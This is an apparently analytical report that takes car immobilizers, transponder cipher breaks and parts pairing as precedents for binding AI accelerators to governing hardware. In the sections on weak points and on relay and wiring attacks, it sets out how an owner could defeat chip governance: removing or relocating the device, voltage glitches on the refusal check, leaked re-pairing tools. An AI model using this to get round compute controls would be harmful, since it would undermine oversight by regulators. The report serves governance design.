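# Car immobilizers and parts pairing as precedents for binding AI chips to governing hardware

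## What it means to bind one component to another

Binding makes one component of a machine work only when a particular other component, or one that holds the right key, is present. Car makers have done this with ignition keys for about thirty years. Phone makers do it with fingerprint sensors, and makers of tractors and server processors also use forms of it. Binding matters to AI governance because some proposals would put the rules for an AI chip in a separate device next to the chip. Those rules hold only if the chip stops working when its owner removes the device.

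The chip in these proposals is an AI accelerator, a processor built for training and running AI models, such as a data-centre GPU. It shares a server with ordinary processors, network cards and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's board that manages power, temperature and firmware, the low-level software stored inside each device. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) says BMCs run separately from the operating system and allow remote control even when the system is shut down. The NSA adds that their firmware is highly privileged. These properties make a BMC a natural place to enforce rules. Governing hardware is any device that a rule-setter uses to measure or limit what an accelerator does, and it is off-die when it is outside the accelerator's own silicon. BMCs, network cards and extra security processors in spare slots are all off-die.

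Off-die hardware is attractive because it could be deployed sooner. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to build governing logic into accelerators and wait for the new chips to displace the old ones. A separate device could be added to existing accelerators. They also warn that an attacker may find such a device easier to decouple from the accelerator. Here the attacker is the server's owner, who has physical access to it and can order spare parts. A binding is meant to stop the owner from removing the device or replacing it with one that approves everything.

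### From the factory key to the refusal

Binding a replaceable part to a machine's main unit begins in the factory, where the maker puts a secret in the part and gives the main unit what it needs to recognize that secret. Both sides may store the same random number *K*, called a shared key. Alternatively, the part stores a private key that never leaves it, and the main unit stores either the matching public key or a means of checking a certificate, which is a signed statement from the maker that a given public key belongs to a genuine part.

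When the machine powers up, the main unit sends the part a challenge *c*, a fresh random number. The part combines *c* with its secret and returns the result. If the two share a key *K*, the response is *r* = *H*(*K*, *c*), where *H* is a hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The main unit computes *H*(*K*, *c*) itself and checks that the two values match. If the part holds a private key instead, the response is a digital signature on *c*, which the main unit verifies with the public key. The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *Challenge-Response Protocol* covers both variants. The secret never crosses the wire in either case, and a recording of an earlier exchange is useless because the next challenge will almost certainly differ. With a 64-bit random challenge, the chance that it matches a given recorded one is 1 in 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 1 in 18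 quintillion.

After that the main unit starts, starts with limits, or refuses to start.

The choice between the two arrangements matters most when somebody opens the main unit. With a shared key, the main unit also holds the secret, so anyone who reads its memory can build a counterfeit part. Reading a public key does not make this possible. An intruder could still replace the public key with a different one, so chip makers like to record keys, or fingerprints of keys, in one-time fuses, which are bits that can be set once and never reset.

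Server makers already have a standard protocol for this exchange, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). The DMTF, an industry body for computer management standards, publishes SPDM, which became an international standard as part of ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). NVIDIA (2025) lists the SPDM challenge among the commands its devices support. Under SPDM, the vendor gives each device its identity during or after manufacture. The DMTF strongly recommends a unique key for every device because the protocol's security depends on identities that are hard to modify, remove or copy.

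SPDM carries the challenge and the response, but according to its statement of scope the standard "does not specify individual policy decisions", so somebody else has to program what happens after a wrong response. The check also usually runs in the wrong direction for governing hardware. In the *SPDM Guide*, a tutorial for programmers, the BMC checks that the GPUs, network cards and power supplies around it are authentic. An accelerator that stops without its controller would have to challenge the controller instead. SPDM allows checks in both directions, but the accelerator's maker would have to build in the challenge and the refusal to run.

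### One unit, any genuine unit, or a distant server

The narrowest kind of binding ties a part to one particular unit. Apple's *Biometric security* describes a key that each built-in fingerprint sensor shares with its own Secure Enclave, the device's security processor. Apple sets a different random key for each sensor at the factory, so a working sensor from an identical phone has the wrong key. A maker can get the same effect with public keys by storing one part's public key in the main unit while both are still in a trusted place such as the factory.

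In a looser kind of binding, the main unit stores the maker's root certificate and accepts any part whose chain of signatures leads back to it. A repairer can then swap genuine parts without anyone's approval. However, an accelerator that accepts any genuine controller can't confirm that it is connected to the one that is supposed to be monitoring it.

A chip can also be bound to something outside the machine. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes operating licences for AI chips. A security module on the chip would block it unless it held an up-to-date licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes an offline version, in which the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations and then slows down or turns off.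 With a licence, the owner has no neighbouring device to unplug, and depends on the issuer still existing in ten years and being willing to renew it.

### Where a binding gives way

One weak point is the secret, which someone may extract from the part or obtain from the maker's staff or servers. Keeping keys inside hardware is hard even for specialists. Petrie and Aarne mention that attackers broke an older IBM cryptographic coprocessor, a device built to guard keys, although they know of no public break of the current IBM models.

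Another is the place where the refusal happens. The secret may be safe and the mathematics sound, and the outcome still hangs on a single step in which some circuit or program turns a wrong answer into a machine that does not start. Anyone who can alter that step has no need of the key. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a momentary disturbance to a chip's supply voltage, which on unprotected devices can make a failed signature check count as a pass. (Designers commonly defend against this by repeating the check.)

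A binding is only as strong as the component that enforces it. If the accelerator doesn't check for the governing device, the owner can get around the device even if it has its own keys, a sealed enclosure and code that outsiders have audited. With no other check in place, the owner can remove the device and keep using the accelerator. If the server's main board cuts the power when the device is missing, the owner can move the accelerator to a different board. If a program on the server does the checking, the owner can run a different program. Petrie and Aarne make this last point about software that keeps a signed record of AI workloads, which can be good evidence of what a developer ran but cannot stop the developer from running something else without the software. The owner loses something by removing the device only if the accelerator itself won't work without it, and the accelerator's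 defences then matter at least as much as the governing device's.

Designers can rely less on a yes-or-no check if the governing device supplies something the accelerator cannot run without. Petrie and Aarne consider placing the device on the path that the accelerator's data must travel, or using an enclosure whose destruction would wipe the key to the accelerator's firmware. They point out that a sophisticated attacker could defeat the second design on every device by obtaining the firmware once, and that a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead spreads the shutoff mechanism across thousands of small blocks inside the accelerator. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that a single enclosed processor is easier to harden physically but creates a single point of failure, while scattered blocks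 offer redundancy but have no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Engineers have not yet settled the question in working hardware, since *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes such enforcement designs as still "largely policy proposals".

The third weak place is re-pairing, which means authorizing a replacement part so that the machine accepts it. Honest repairers need this because a new part holds the wrong key, but whatever does the authorizing (a dealer's tool, a website, a password) can do the same for a dishonest customer. Apple's external keyboard with a fingerprint sensor is a permissive example. According to Apple, the keyboard and the computer first establish each other's identity through Apple's certificate authority, and users can carry out the pairing themselves, confirming it with two presses of the power button. Requiring only that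 someone be at the machine suits a keyboard, but it would not work for governing hardware, where the person at the machine is the one the lock constrains. If a maker allowed no re-pairing at all, every failed controller would make a working accelerator unusable.

### Class breaks and per-unit work

A weakness matters more if an attacker can exploit it on every machine without starting again each time. The security writer Bruce Schneier popularized the term "class break" for a discovery that defeats every unit of a design with little extra effort per unit. *Class Breaks* (2017), published on Schneier on Security, uses door locks as an example. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with the next. But a flaw in an electronic hotel lock may let someone make a card that opens every door, and once that person publishes the software,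 people with no skill can do it too.

If an attack costs *F* to develop and *m* to apply to each machine, defeating *N* machines costs *F* + *mN*. As a hypothetical example, suppose an owner wants to free 10,000 accelerators from their governing hardware. An attack that needs no research but takes $500 of a technician's time per machine costs $5 million. A flaw that costs $1 million to find and nothing to reuse works out to $100 per machine, or $10 per machine if it is used on 100,000. Using the flaw also leaves far less physical evidence than having a technician work on each machine.

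Unique keys help because a key taken from one unit opens only that unit. They do not protect the refusal step, which usually runs the same code on the same circuit in every unit of a model, and they do not help if a re-pairing tool that works on all units leaks. Petrie and Aarne therefore want governing hardware to withstand all non-invasive attacks, which can be repeated across many units, and rely on the enclosure to protect against physical attacks. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that somebody opened it. They think this is enough where inspectors can visit, since opening a large fraction of the accelerators in a data centre without detection would probably be difficult. A tamper-responsive enclosure disables the device as somebody opens it, and they consider this necessary against an owner who does not mind getting caught.

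### Locks for the owner and locks against the owner

A car immobilizer stops the engine from starting unless it recognizes an authorized key. It protects the owner against a thief, who has only a few minutes in the street to defeat it. Other locks, built from much the same parts, restrict the machine's owner instead.

The distinction was discussed at length in 2003, when computer makers were planning to add security chips to PCs under the name "trusted computing". One planned feature, remote attestation, would let a PC prove to an outsider which software it was running. In *Trusted Computing*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Schoen (2003) objected that the design failed to distinguish software that protects owners against attack from software that protects a computer against its owner. A bank or a website could demand the proof and turn away anyone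 whose software it disliked. Schoen did not oppose the chips themselves. "Helping computer owners defend their computers against attacks is progress in computer security," he said in EFF's announcement, but treating the owners as "the bad guys" was not.

Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed a control that would let only the owner make a trusted computing chip issue a report of the owner's choosing. Owners could still detect tampering by others. The industry group behind the chips resisted the idea, but Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* endorsed it as a small change that would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security. Designers of governing hardware can't adopt this compromise, because an override would let owners cancel the rule the hardware is meant to enforce.

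The writer Cory Doctorow later made the same point in *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing* (2012), where he imagines one security chip set up in two ways. In "lockdown", the chip comes with a list of trusted keys and starts only software signed with those keys. In "certainty", the owner writes the list. The hardware is identical, and whoever chooses the keys has control. People can disagree about which setup a product fits. CNAS offers Apple's Secure Enclave as a model of a customer-first mechanism, partly because it helps keep unauthorized applications off the device, while Doctorow counts the iPhone's refusal to run unapproved software as lockdown.

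Doctorow also claims that locks against owners do not work, because skilled attackers always break them almost at once and then everybody has the method. His evidence comes from copy protection on music and films, where one unprotected copy is enough to defeat the purpose. A lock on a physical machine might do better, since each machine needs its own bypass unless there is a class break. On the other side of the ledger, an owner has years of undisturbed access, money, and often a repair trade with its own reasons to get past the lock. CNAS concedes that commercial versions of the hardware it favours typically have no defence designed for a well-resourced attacker with physical access. How long such locks last is an empirical matter, and cars, phones, tractors and server processors supply a record of it. Five questions make those cases comparable:

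1. What did the maker bind to what, and was it to one unit, to any unit with the maker's key, or to a remote server?
2. Who can re-pair a replacement: the owner, any repairer, a dealer, or only the maker?
3. What failed, when, and at which layer: the secret, the refusal or the re-pairing process?
4. Who sold the way around, and for how much? The trade in tools, parts and services that defeat a lock is its circumvention market, and a falling price there is often the clearest sign of a class break.
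5. Who bore the cost of the lock, and how did they react? Some owners never notice a lock, some pay a dealer, some buy the bypass, and some go to their legislators for a right to repair.

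## Car immobilizers: how they work and what they did to theft

The car immobilizer is a good first case because its effects are unusually easy to measure. Police and insurers record stolen cars, and several governments required manufacturers to fit immobilizers from a known date, so researchers can compare theft rates for cars made before and after it. It is also the most favorable case for binding, because the car's owner wants the lock to work.

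### From the key to the engine

In an older car, turning the key does little more than complete an electrical circuit between the battery and the starter. A thief can complete the circuit some other way, which is hot-wiring. An immobilizer adds a second condition. The head of the key holds a transponder, a small radio chip that usually has no battery, and a coil of wire surrounds the ignition lock. When the driver turns the key in a modern system, the following happens in a fraction of a second:

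1. The coil produces a weak radio field, and the transponder draws its power from that field.
2. The car sends a challenge, and the transponder returns its response.
3. The immobilizer's electronics check the response. If it is right, they send a command to the engine's electronic control unit (ECU), the small computer that runs the engine.
4. The ECU permits fuel and ignition. If no valid command arrives, it leaves them off and the engine does not run.

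The security company Kaspersky describes the same sequence, in which the car sends a request, the key answers, and a command then goes to the ECU.

The last step defeats hot-wiring. The engine's computer withholds fuel and spark, and a modern engine cannot run without that computer, so bypassing the ignition switch does not get the engine running. A thief has to obtain a key that the car recognizes, or change or replace the electronics that check it. For an AI accelerator, the equivalent would be a check inside the accelerator itself, with the governing device acting as the key.

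Some immobilizers do not use a challenge. According to Jalopnik's *Are Immobilizers Effective At Preventing Car Thefts?*, General Motors put a resistor in the key of the 1986 Chevrolet Corvette, and the car started only if the current through the resistor was correct. Some later "read-only" transponders returned a fixed code, which a thief could copy.

### Where the law required them

Europe was first to require immobilizers, after a wave of professional theft. When the Iron Curtain fell in 1989, gangs began taking cars from Western Europe to sell in the East, and annual car thefts in the former West Germany more than doubled between 1990 and 1992, according to Michigan Public's *Someone stole my truck* (2022). In November 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring electronic immobilizers in all new passenger cars sold from October 1998. Australia required them in new cars from July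 2001, and Canada did so in 2007.

Western Australia also tried to get immobilizers into cars already on the road. It began subsidizing them in 1997 and, when owners lost interest, made them compulsory in 1999 for any used passenger car that changed ownership.

The United States has no national requirement for immobilizers, but a 1984 law gave manufacturers a weaker incentive to fit them. It required them to mark 14 parts on models that thieves often stole, but exempted models with an anti-theft device that regulators thought likely to work as well as marking. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) estimates that the share of new Dutch cars with an immobilizer rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. By 2010, almost 90% of all cars on Dutch roads had one, compared with about a third in the US.

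### The Dutch natural experiment

Simply comparing cars with and without immobilizers would be misleading, because the cars with them are newer and theft risk changes with a car's age. Owners who pay extra for security may also differ from owners who don't. The EU rule removed much of this problem by making immobilizers depend on the year a car was built, regardless of its theft risk.

Van Ours and Vollaard used Dutch registry data on all cars stolen from 1995 to 2008. They chose 24 common models, from the Renault Twingo to the BMW 5-series, and calculated a theft rate for each model at each age in each calendar year, which gave them 3,597 observations. They left out models whose immobilizer arrived together with a major redesign, because the redesign might itself have changed how attractive or how easy the car was to steal. Their main regression was

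ln(theft rate) = β × (share of cars with a standard immobilizer) + calendar year + age + model + year of manufacture + error

The calendar-year term absorbs anything that affected all cars in a given year, including a general fall in crime. The year-of-manufacture term absorbs gradual improvements in cars. β can still be estimated separately because manufacturers made the immobilizer standard in different models at different times between 1995 and 1998.

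They estimated that the device cut a car's risk of theft by 72%. Part of the difference between protected and unprotected cars arose because thieves moved to older cars. Once protected cars of a model were on the market, theft of the unprotected ones ran about 26% higher, although this estimate was imprecise. Subtracting that increase from the 72% leaves a net fall of 46%. A rougher comparison in the same paper, 75% minus 25%, gives the "50 percent" in its abstract.

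*The engine immobiliser* (2016), the journal version, puts the net fall at 40%. According to Farrell's *The great American car crime decline* (2025), the journal version starts from a lower gross effect of at least 60% and reduces it by a third for displacement. Part of the revision may be arithmetic, because the working paper treats the regression's log changes as percentages. A log change of −0.46 is a fall of 1 − *e*<sup>−0.46</sup>, or 37%, so 40% is the better figure to quote.

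The estimated effect on theft was about twice as large for city and economy cars as for the other segments, and for executive cars such as the Mercedes E-class it was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Van Ours and Vollaard think this is because different kinds of thieves targeted different cars. Joyriders, who wanted any easy car, mostly gave up, but some professionals, who wanted particular cars, stole the keys from homes, showrooms and jackets in restaurants, or took the car away on a flatbed truck. An owner who wants to free a data centre full of AI chips from their governing hardware looks much more like the professional than the joyrider.

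Cars built up to ten years after the change were about as hard to steal as the first cars built after it, even though some thieves had by then learned to reprogram the car's electronics.

Before the change, thieves stole about 0.5% of Dutch cars a year, and a car lasts about 14.5 years. If immobilizers prevent 40% of thefts, each immobilizer prevents 0.005 × 0.40 × 14.5 = 0.029 thefts over the life of the car, so it takes about 34 cars to avert one theft. A Dutch certification body estimated the extra manufacturing cost at no more than €50 per car, or about €1,700 per theft averted. Estimates in the working paper of what a theft costs society range from €5,000 to €12,000, roughly three to seven times the cost of averting one.

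That result depends on a high theft rate. If thieves would have stolen only 0.1% of cars a year without immobilizers, preventing one theft would require fitting the device to 172 cars, at a cost of about €8,600. The calculation counts only the cost of building the device into the car, not what owners later pay for replacement keys.

### Not all immobilizers protected cars

Australian cars had many kinds of immobilizer before the country made them mandatory, so researchers could compare designs. Potter and Thomas, in *Engine Immobilisers*, matched police records of thefts in 2000 against registrations at the end of that year. They counted a car as having an immobilizer only if the manufacturer fitted one as standard, and they treated Western Australia separately because so many owners there had added their own.

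| Cars in Australia, without Western Australia | Thefts per 10,000 registered, all cars | Thefts per 10,000 registered, cars built after 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| No immobilizer | 140.1 | 47.8 |
| Immobilizer below the Australian Standard | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| Immobilizer meeting the Australian Standard | 29.1 | 29.0 |

Among cars built after 1991, those with immobilizers that met the standard had a theft rate 39% lower than those with no immobilizer. Cars with substandard immobilizers had a theft rate no lower than cars with none. All immobilizers look highly effective in the first column of figures, but this is mostly due to the age of the cars.

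Many of the substandard systems had a timed override that switched the immobilizer off, usually 30 minutes to two hours after a failed attempt to start the car. For systems that paired an encrypted code with a radio remote, the theft rate was 34.7 per 10,000 without an override and 63.0 with one. This comparison alone probably doesn't show that the override caused the extra thefts, because it was very common in Holdens and thieves may simply have preferred Holdens. Ford removed the override from its Falcons and related models during 1997, and the cars without it had a theft rate of 41.5, only slightly lower than the 45.0 for earlier ones.

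The cipher itself seems to have made only a modest difference. Transponders with a fixed, copyable code had a theft rate of 29.6, compared with 23.4 for encrypted ones. Perhaps few Australian thieves were copying codes yet in 2000, so encryption could prevent few thefts.

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of crime programmes, rates immobilizers "Effective" based on this study, but notes that Potter and Thomas did not account for cases where theft was already falling before immobilizers were introduced, or check whether thieves moved to unprotected cars. Kriven and Ziersch found in *New Car Security and Shifting Vehicle Theft Patterns in Australia* (2007) that thefts of new cars fell after the July 2001 mandate.

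### How much of the fall belongs to the immobilizer

Car theft fell greatly in rich countries after the early 1990s, and researchers disagree about how much immobilizers contributed. Farrell makes the strongest claim, arguing that they caused the entire 80% fall in US vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020, even though no law required them.

His best evidence is General Motors, which added immobilizers to most of its high-theft models between 1986 and 1994. He compared GM models that received them with similar American models that did not. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, average annual thefts per 1,000 cars fell 78% in the GM group, from 9.5 to 2.1, but only from 4.5 to 4.3 in the comparison group. A general fall in crime is unlikely to explain the difference, because it should have reduced thefts in both groups.

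It is much harder to show that immobilizers caused the whole national decline. The GM figures cover only cars stolen in the year they were made, and they stop in 1995. Theft rates for Chryslers and Hondas rose as GM and Ford cars became harder to steal, which Farrell thinks was probably displacement. Other researchers give immobilizers less credit. An American study from 2012 concluded that manufacturers had fitted them too slowly and to too few cars to explain the early fall, and studies of England and Australia credited them with only about half of the fall in theft. In Australia, theft of older cars fell along with theft of new ones, which a device fitted only to new cars should not cause. Farrell responds that Australia also ran a programme to retrofit older cars, and that manufacturers elsewhere protected the riskiest models years before the law required it.

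A Home Office study, as summarized by the crime policy writer Russell Webster, found that immobilizers do little at first, because thieves switch to older cars, and that theft drops sharply once most cars have them. A slow start followed by a steep fall is therefore consistent with a strong effect, but it also makes the effect harder to separate from other changes in those years.

The biggest difficulty is separating the effect of immobilizers from that of other security features. In the UK, central locking went from 35% of cars in 1991 to 85% in 2005. Van Ours and Vollaard argue that features like this spread too gradually to produce the sudden break in theft they found when immobilizers were introduced, which seems reasonable for central locking. But if a manufacturer improved its door locks in the same model and year that it added an immobilizer, their method would attribute the effects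 of both to the immobilizer. Farrell concedes that door deadlocks need more study. He also suggests that immobilizers may have driven the wider fall in crime, since car theft is often a young offender's first crime, but his data on car theft cannot settle that.

### Hyundai and Kia, the makers that left it out

Something close to the reverse experiment later took place in the United States, where Hyundai and Kia were slow to make immobilizers standard. Immobilizers were standard on only 17% of their 2011 models, against 92% of other brands' models, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024). The figures come from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a non-profit that analyses US insurance claims. Hyundai and Kia had immobilizers on 84% of their 2022 models and all of their 2023 models.

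Before 2020, theft claims for these cars were close to the national average despite the missing immobilizers. During the pandemic, people began posting videos that showed how to start the cars with common household items. The missing immobilizer had in effect become a class break that anybody with a phone could learn to exploit. By the second half of 2023, insurers were receiving 11.7 theft claims a year per 1,000 insured Hyundais and Kias, more than eight times the rate for other brands. So the lack of an immobilizer was not enough by itself to cause the wave. The wave also required a widely known method, and the number of unprotected cars then determined how much damage that method could do.

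In February 2023 the companies began offering a software upgrade through dealers. An upgraded car starts only if the key or an identical duplicate is in the ignition, and it has a window sticker to warn thieves. HLDI compared upgraded cars with eligible cars without the upgrade, adjusting for factors including model, state, population density and the driver's age. Through December 2023, upgraded cars had 53% fewer theft claims of all kinds and 64% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle.

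The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) adds another year of data and lowers the estimates to 46% and 52%. One reason the estimates fell is that thefts of cars without the upgrade were also falling. HLDI suspects that publicity deterred thieves from stealing either kind of car, in which case the comparison understates the upgrade's effect. The comparison could also overstate the effect, because owners who visit a dealer for the upgrade may be more careful about where they park, which HLDI could not measure.

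Upgraded cars also had 50% more vandalism claims, presumably because thieves broke in before finding out the car would not start. The upgrade works only if the driver locks the car with the key fob, and many people use the switch on the door instead. Some versions could not be upgraded because they had no alarm system.

By December 2024, only about 40% of the eligible cars on the companies' lists had the upgrade, although those lists may include cars that no longer exist. The companies themselves had put the share at about 60% that July. These owners had good reason to want the lock, whereas operators asked to add governing hardware to accelerators already in service would have much less reason to cooperate.

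Courts were still deciding in 2026 who should pay for the thefts. Owners had sued Hyundai and Kia over the missing immobilizers, and their class action reached final judgment on 29 October 2024, according to *Hyundai / Kia Car Theft Defect Class-Action Lawsuit* (2022), a web page by Hagens Berman, a law firm that brought the case. Jalopnik reports that a settlement now requires both companies to fit immobilizers as standard in all new cars, which they were already doing by then.

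About 200 insurers are also seeking more than $1 billion to recover what they paid out on thefts and damage, as Leong reported in *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup* (2026). A lower court had dismissed their claims against the Korean parent companies, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived them on 14 September 2026. It did not decide whether selling a car without an immobilizer makes the manufacturer liable for its theft. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Hyundai, Kia Parent Cos. Can't Slip Theft MDL*, the lower court must first decide whether it has jurisdiction over the parent companies.

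## How immobilizers were defeated, and who may make a new key

While car theft was falling, academic researchers worked out how to copy the transponders in car keys. Between 2005 and 2020 they published methods for breaking four widely used designs, each of which had by then been on the market for at least ten years. Judging by the theft figures, thieves made little use of these findings for a long time. When theft rose again, organized gangs mostly bypassed the transponder.

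### Four broken transponders

The chip maker and the car maker both affect how hard a transponder is to copy. The chip maker chooses the length of the secret key and the cipher, which is the formula that turns a key and a challenge into a response. The car maker then gives each car its own key, and choosing those keys carelessly can make the transponder easy to copy even if the chip is well designed.

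In *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device* (2005), Bono, Green and colleagues broke DST40, a Texas Instruments transponder, and started their own 2005 Ford Escape with an electronic imitation of its key. In *Gone in 360 Seconds* (2012), Verdult, Garcia and Balasch did the same to more than 20 vehicles with Hitag2, a transponder from the chip maker NXP that was then the most widely used in immobilizers. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) showed how to break a Swiss design common in Volkswagens and Audis. *Dismantling DST80-based Immobiliser Systems* (Wouters, Van den Herrewegen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to break Texas Instruments' replacement for DST40.

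| Transponder | On the market from | Break published | Kind of weakness | Makes affected | Could cars on the road be fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DST40 | 1995 | 2005, after 10 years | Short key (40 bits), secret cipher | Ford and others | Only with new keys, at great expense |
| Hitag2 | 1996 | 2012, after 16 years | Short key (48 bits), flawed secret cipher, some default keys | At least 34 makes, over 200 models | Not the cipher, which is part of the chip |
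| Megamos Crypto | 1997 or earlier | 2015, after about 18 years (found in 2012) | Flawed secret cipher, some predictable keys, some chips left unlocked | Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen, Volvo and others | Partly: owners could lock an unlocked chip but not change the cipher |
| DST80 | 2008 | 2020, after 12 years | Predictable keys, or a careless setting in Tesla's case | Toyota, Kia, Hyundai, Tesla | Tesla yes, by a software update over the air; the others had no such route |

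A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and Bono and colleagues built an array of sixteen programmable chips that found the right one in under an hour. Each additional bit doubles the work. At the same speed, a 48-bit key would take up to 11 days and an 80-bit key more than 100 million years, so Texas Instruments' move to 80 bits should have been enough to protect the key.

The 80-bit keys were weaker than their length suggested because the car makers did not choose the bits at random. Wouters and colleagues found that keys for Kia and Hyundai cars contained only 24 unpredictable bits, or about 17 million possibilities, which the 2005 equipment could have tried in a fraction of a second. Toyota calculated each key from three constants and information that the transponder gives to any reader, such as its serial number. Someone who learned the formula from one immobilizer could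 work out the key to any car that used it, a class break. The researchers left the constants out of their paper at the manufacturers' request.

The chip makers also kept all four ciphers secret. As far as is publicly known, each stayed secret for about a decade, but the secrecy prevented outside reviews that might have caught the flaws early. Bono and colleagues reconstructed the DST40 cipher from a rough published diagram and the chip's responses, while Wouters and colleagues found the DST80 cipher in the firmware of a car part. Publicly reviewed ciphers were already available, and NXP had been urging car makers for years to move to chips that used them. Verdult and colleagues put the extra cost at a dollar or less per chip.

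Car makers were slow to replace a broken cipher. Wouters, Marin and colleagues (2019) found DST40 in the keyless systems of expensive modern cars, including some from Tesla and McLaren, 14 years after Bono and colleagues had broken it. This was partly because car models stay in production for years, and a new transponder has to work with the electronics around it. The newer DST80 could usually run in the older chip's mode, and a careless setting in one version of Tesla's key fob cut its 80-bit key to an effective 41 bits.

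### Volkswagen goes to court

The Megamos Crypto findings took almost three years to reach print. The researchers told the chip's maker, EM Microelectronic, in November 2012 and planned to publish at a security conference in August 2013. Volkswagen learned of the paper on 23 May 2013 and asked the High Court in London to stop the researchers from publishing the cipher. On 25 June Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary injunction. He accepted that academic free speech mattered but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars", as quoted in York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*. Verdult still gave a talk at the conference but could not mention the flaw, according to Communications of the ACM.

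The researchers found the cipher inside Tango Programmer, a tool for making replacement car keys that a Bulgarian company sold for an initial €1,000, and did not take it from Volkswagen or from the chip. The legal scholar Robert Carolina and the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson criticized the judgment in a paper quoted by barnoldlaw (2013). They note that reverse engineering the chip in a laboratory would have cost about €50,000, so anyone with a modest budget could have obtained the algorithm. They thought the judge concluded too quickly that the tool's maker had misappropriated a trade secret.

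They also thought the judge had misunderstood "responsible disclosure", the practice of warning a manufacturer privately and fixing a publication date from the start. The date gives the manufacturer a reason to act. Six months is usual for hardware, and these researchers had allowed nine. The judge thought responsible academics would have agreed to wait a little longer.

A longer delay before publication helps only if someone can use the extra time. Verdult and colleagues understood that the industry had taken measures against predictable keys and unlocked chips, but fixing the flaws in the cipher required a new design, and cars already on the road would keep the old one. The injunction also left the cipher in the key-making tools that already contained it. Any tool that makes valid keys without contacting the manufacturer has to contain whatever makes a key valid, so selling the tool also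 distributes the secret. A maker of governing hardware that gave its repairers a stand-alone re-pairing tool would run the same risk.

### Why theft stayed low

Vehicle theft in England and Wales kept falling until 2014, nine years after the first break. Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a review for the Home Office, offered four possible reasons. There might be fewer would-be thieves. The price of the equipment, and the need to buy it in advance, might put off opportunists. Cameras and other security might still make theft unattractive. The last possibility, which they considered the most worrying, was that word might not have spread yet.

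The cameras look like the weakest explanation. In 2014/15 the police closed 86% of recorded vehicle thefts without identifying a suspect and charged somebody in only 5%, and detection rates had hardly changed while theft rose and fell. Cameras should also protect old and new cars equally, but in London in 2014, cars built in the 1980s, which made up less than 2% of vehicles on the road, were still more likely to be stolen than newer ones.

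A shortage of people willing to steal vehicles can't fully explain the fall in car thefts either. Between 2012 and 2014 car thefts in London fell by 15%, or about 2,800, while motorbike thefts rose by 44%, or about 2,900. Morgan and colleagues found no direct evidence that car thieves had switched to motorbikes, but they point out that a thief can carry a motorbike away without defeating its immobilizer.

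This leaves the cost of the tools and the spread of knowledge. The Hyundai and Kia thefts in the US help separate the two, since that method cost almost nothing and amateurs took it up as soon as the videos appeared. Methods for defeating a working immobilizer were also online by 2016, but they required special equipment, and no comparable wave of amateurs followed. The comparison is only suggestive because it spans different countries and years, but it fits the idea that having to buy a tool and plan a theft stops most casual thieves.

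The published breaks were also less convenient for a thief than they sound. Bono and colleagues stressed that their attack did not make cars easy to steal. A thief still had to get close to the right key or listen while its owner used it, and then get into the car. The researchers had already covered the development cost *F*, but *m*, the work on each car, remained considerable. A professional would prefer a method that worked on a parked car without the owner present.

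### Around the cipher

A keyless car unlocks and starts when it detects the key nearby, so the driver can leave the key in a pocket. Researchers showed in 2011 that fairly standard radio equipment could relay the signals between a car and a key some distance away. The genuine key then answers the car's challenge correctly, and the car starts. A stronger cipher doesn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't involve breaking the cipher.

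The exchange proves that the car is in contact with the right key, but not that the key is close by. Governing hardware could have the same weakness. An accelerator might get correct answers from a genuine controller that is in another room or attached to another server, where it measures nothing useful.

Thieves can also get around an immobilizer through the car's internal wiring. In many cars the immobilizer's command to the engine's computer travels over a network shared with other parts. *Will an immobilizer save your car from being stolen?* (Ferapontov, 2020) describes Wouter Bokslag's study of this link in three popular small cars from about 2009. Bokslag needed only seconds on one car, and about 15 minutes on another, to recover the code that authorizes a new key. The third car's internal protocol had no obvious flaw, but its key imitated an older transponder similar to Hitag2, so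 thieves could attack the key instead. In 2019 manufacturers were still fitting each of the three systems to some cars.

In the first two cars, an attacker did not need to break the transponder's cipher, because the code for adding a key was easier to get than the key itself. This is the re-pairing weakness described at the start of this report, and here it gives the thief a working key without leaving any sign of damage on the car. Dutch police had told Verdult, Garcia and Ege that cars sometimes disappeared without explanation, and that they strongly suspected so-called diagnostic devices, which can start a car without a genuine key.

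The tools became easier to obtain as the methods moved away from cryptography:

- In 2005 Bono and colleagues estimated that a self-contained device for copying DST40 keys would cost several hundred dollars to build, but it required engineering skill.
- In 2012 the radio board used in the Hitag2 research cost about $200, and the rest of the work ran on ordinary hardware.
- By 2013 a finished key-programming tool cost €1,000, and it handled several makes of transponder.
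- In 2023 the engineer Ken Tindell described a device, disguised as a portable speaker, that thieves used on Toyotas through the internal wiring. Such devices sold for thousands of euros, although the parts inside cost about $10.

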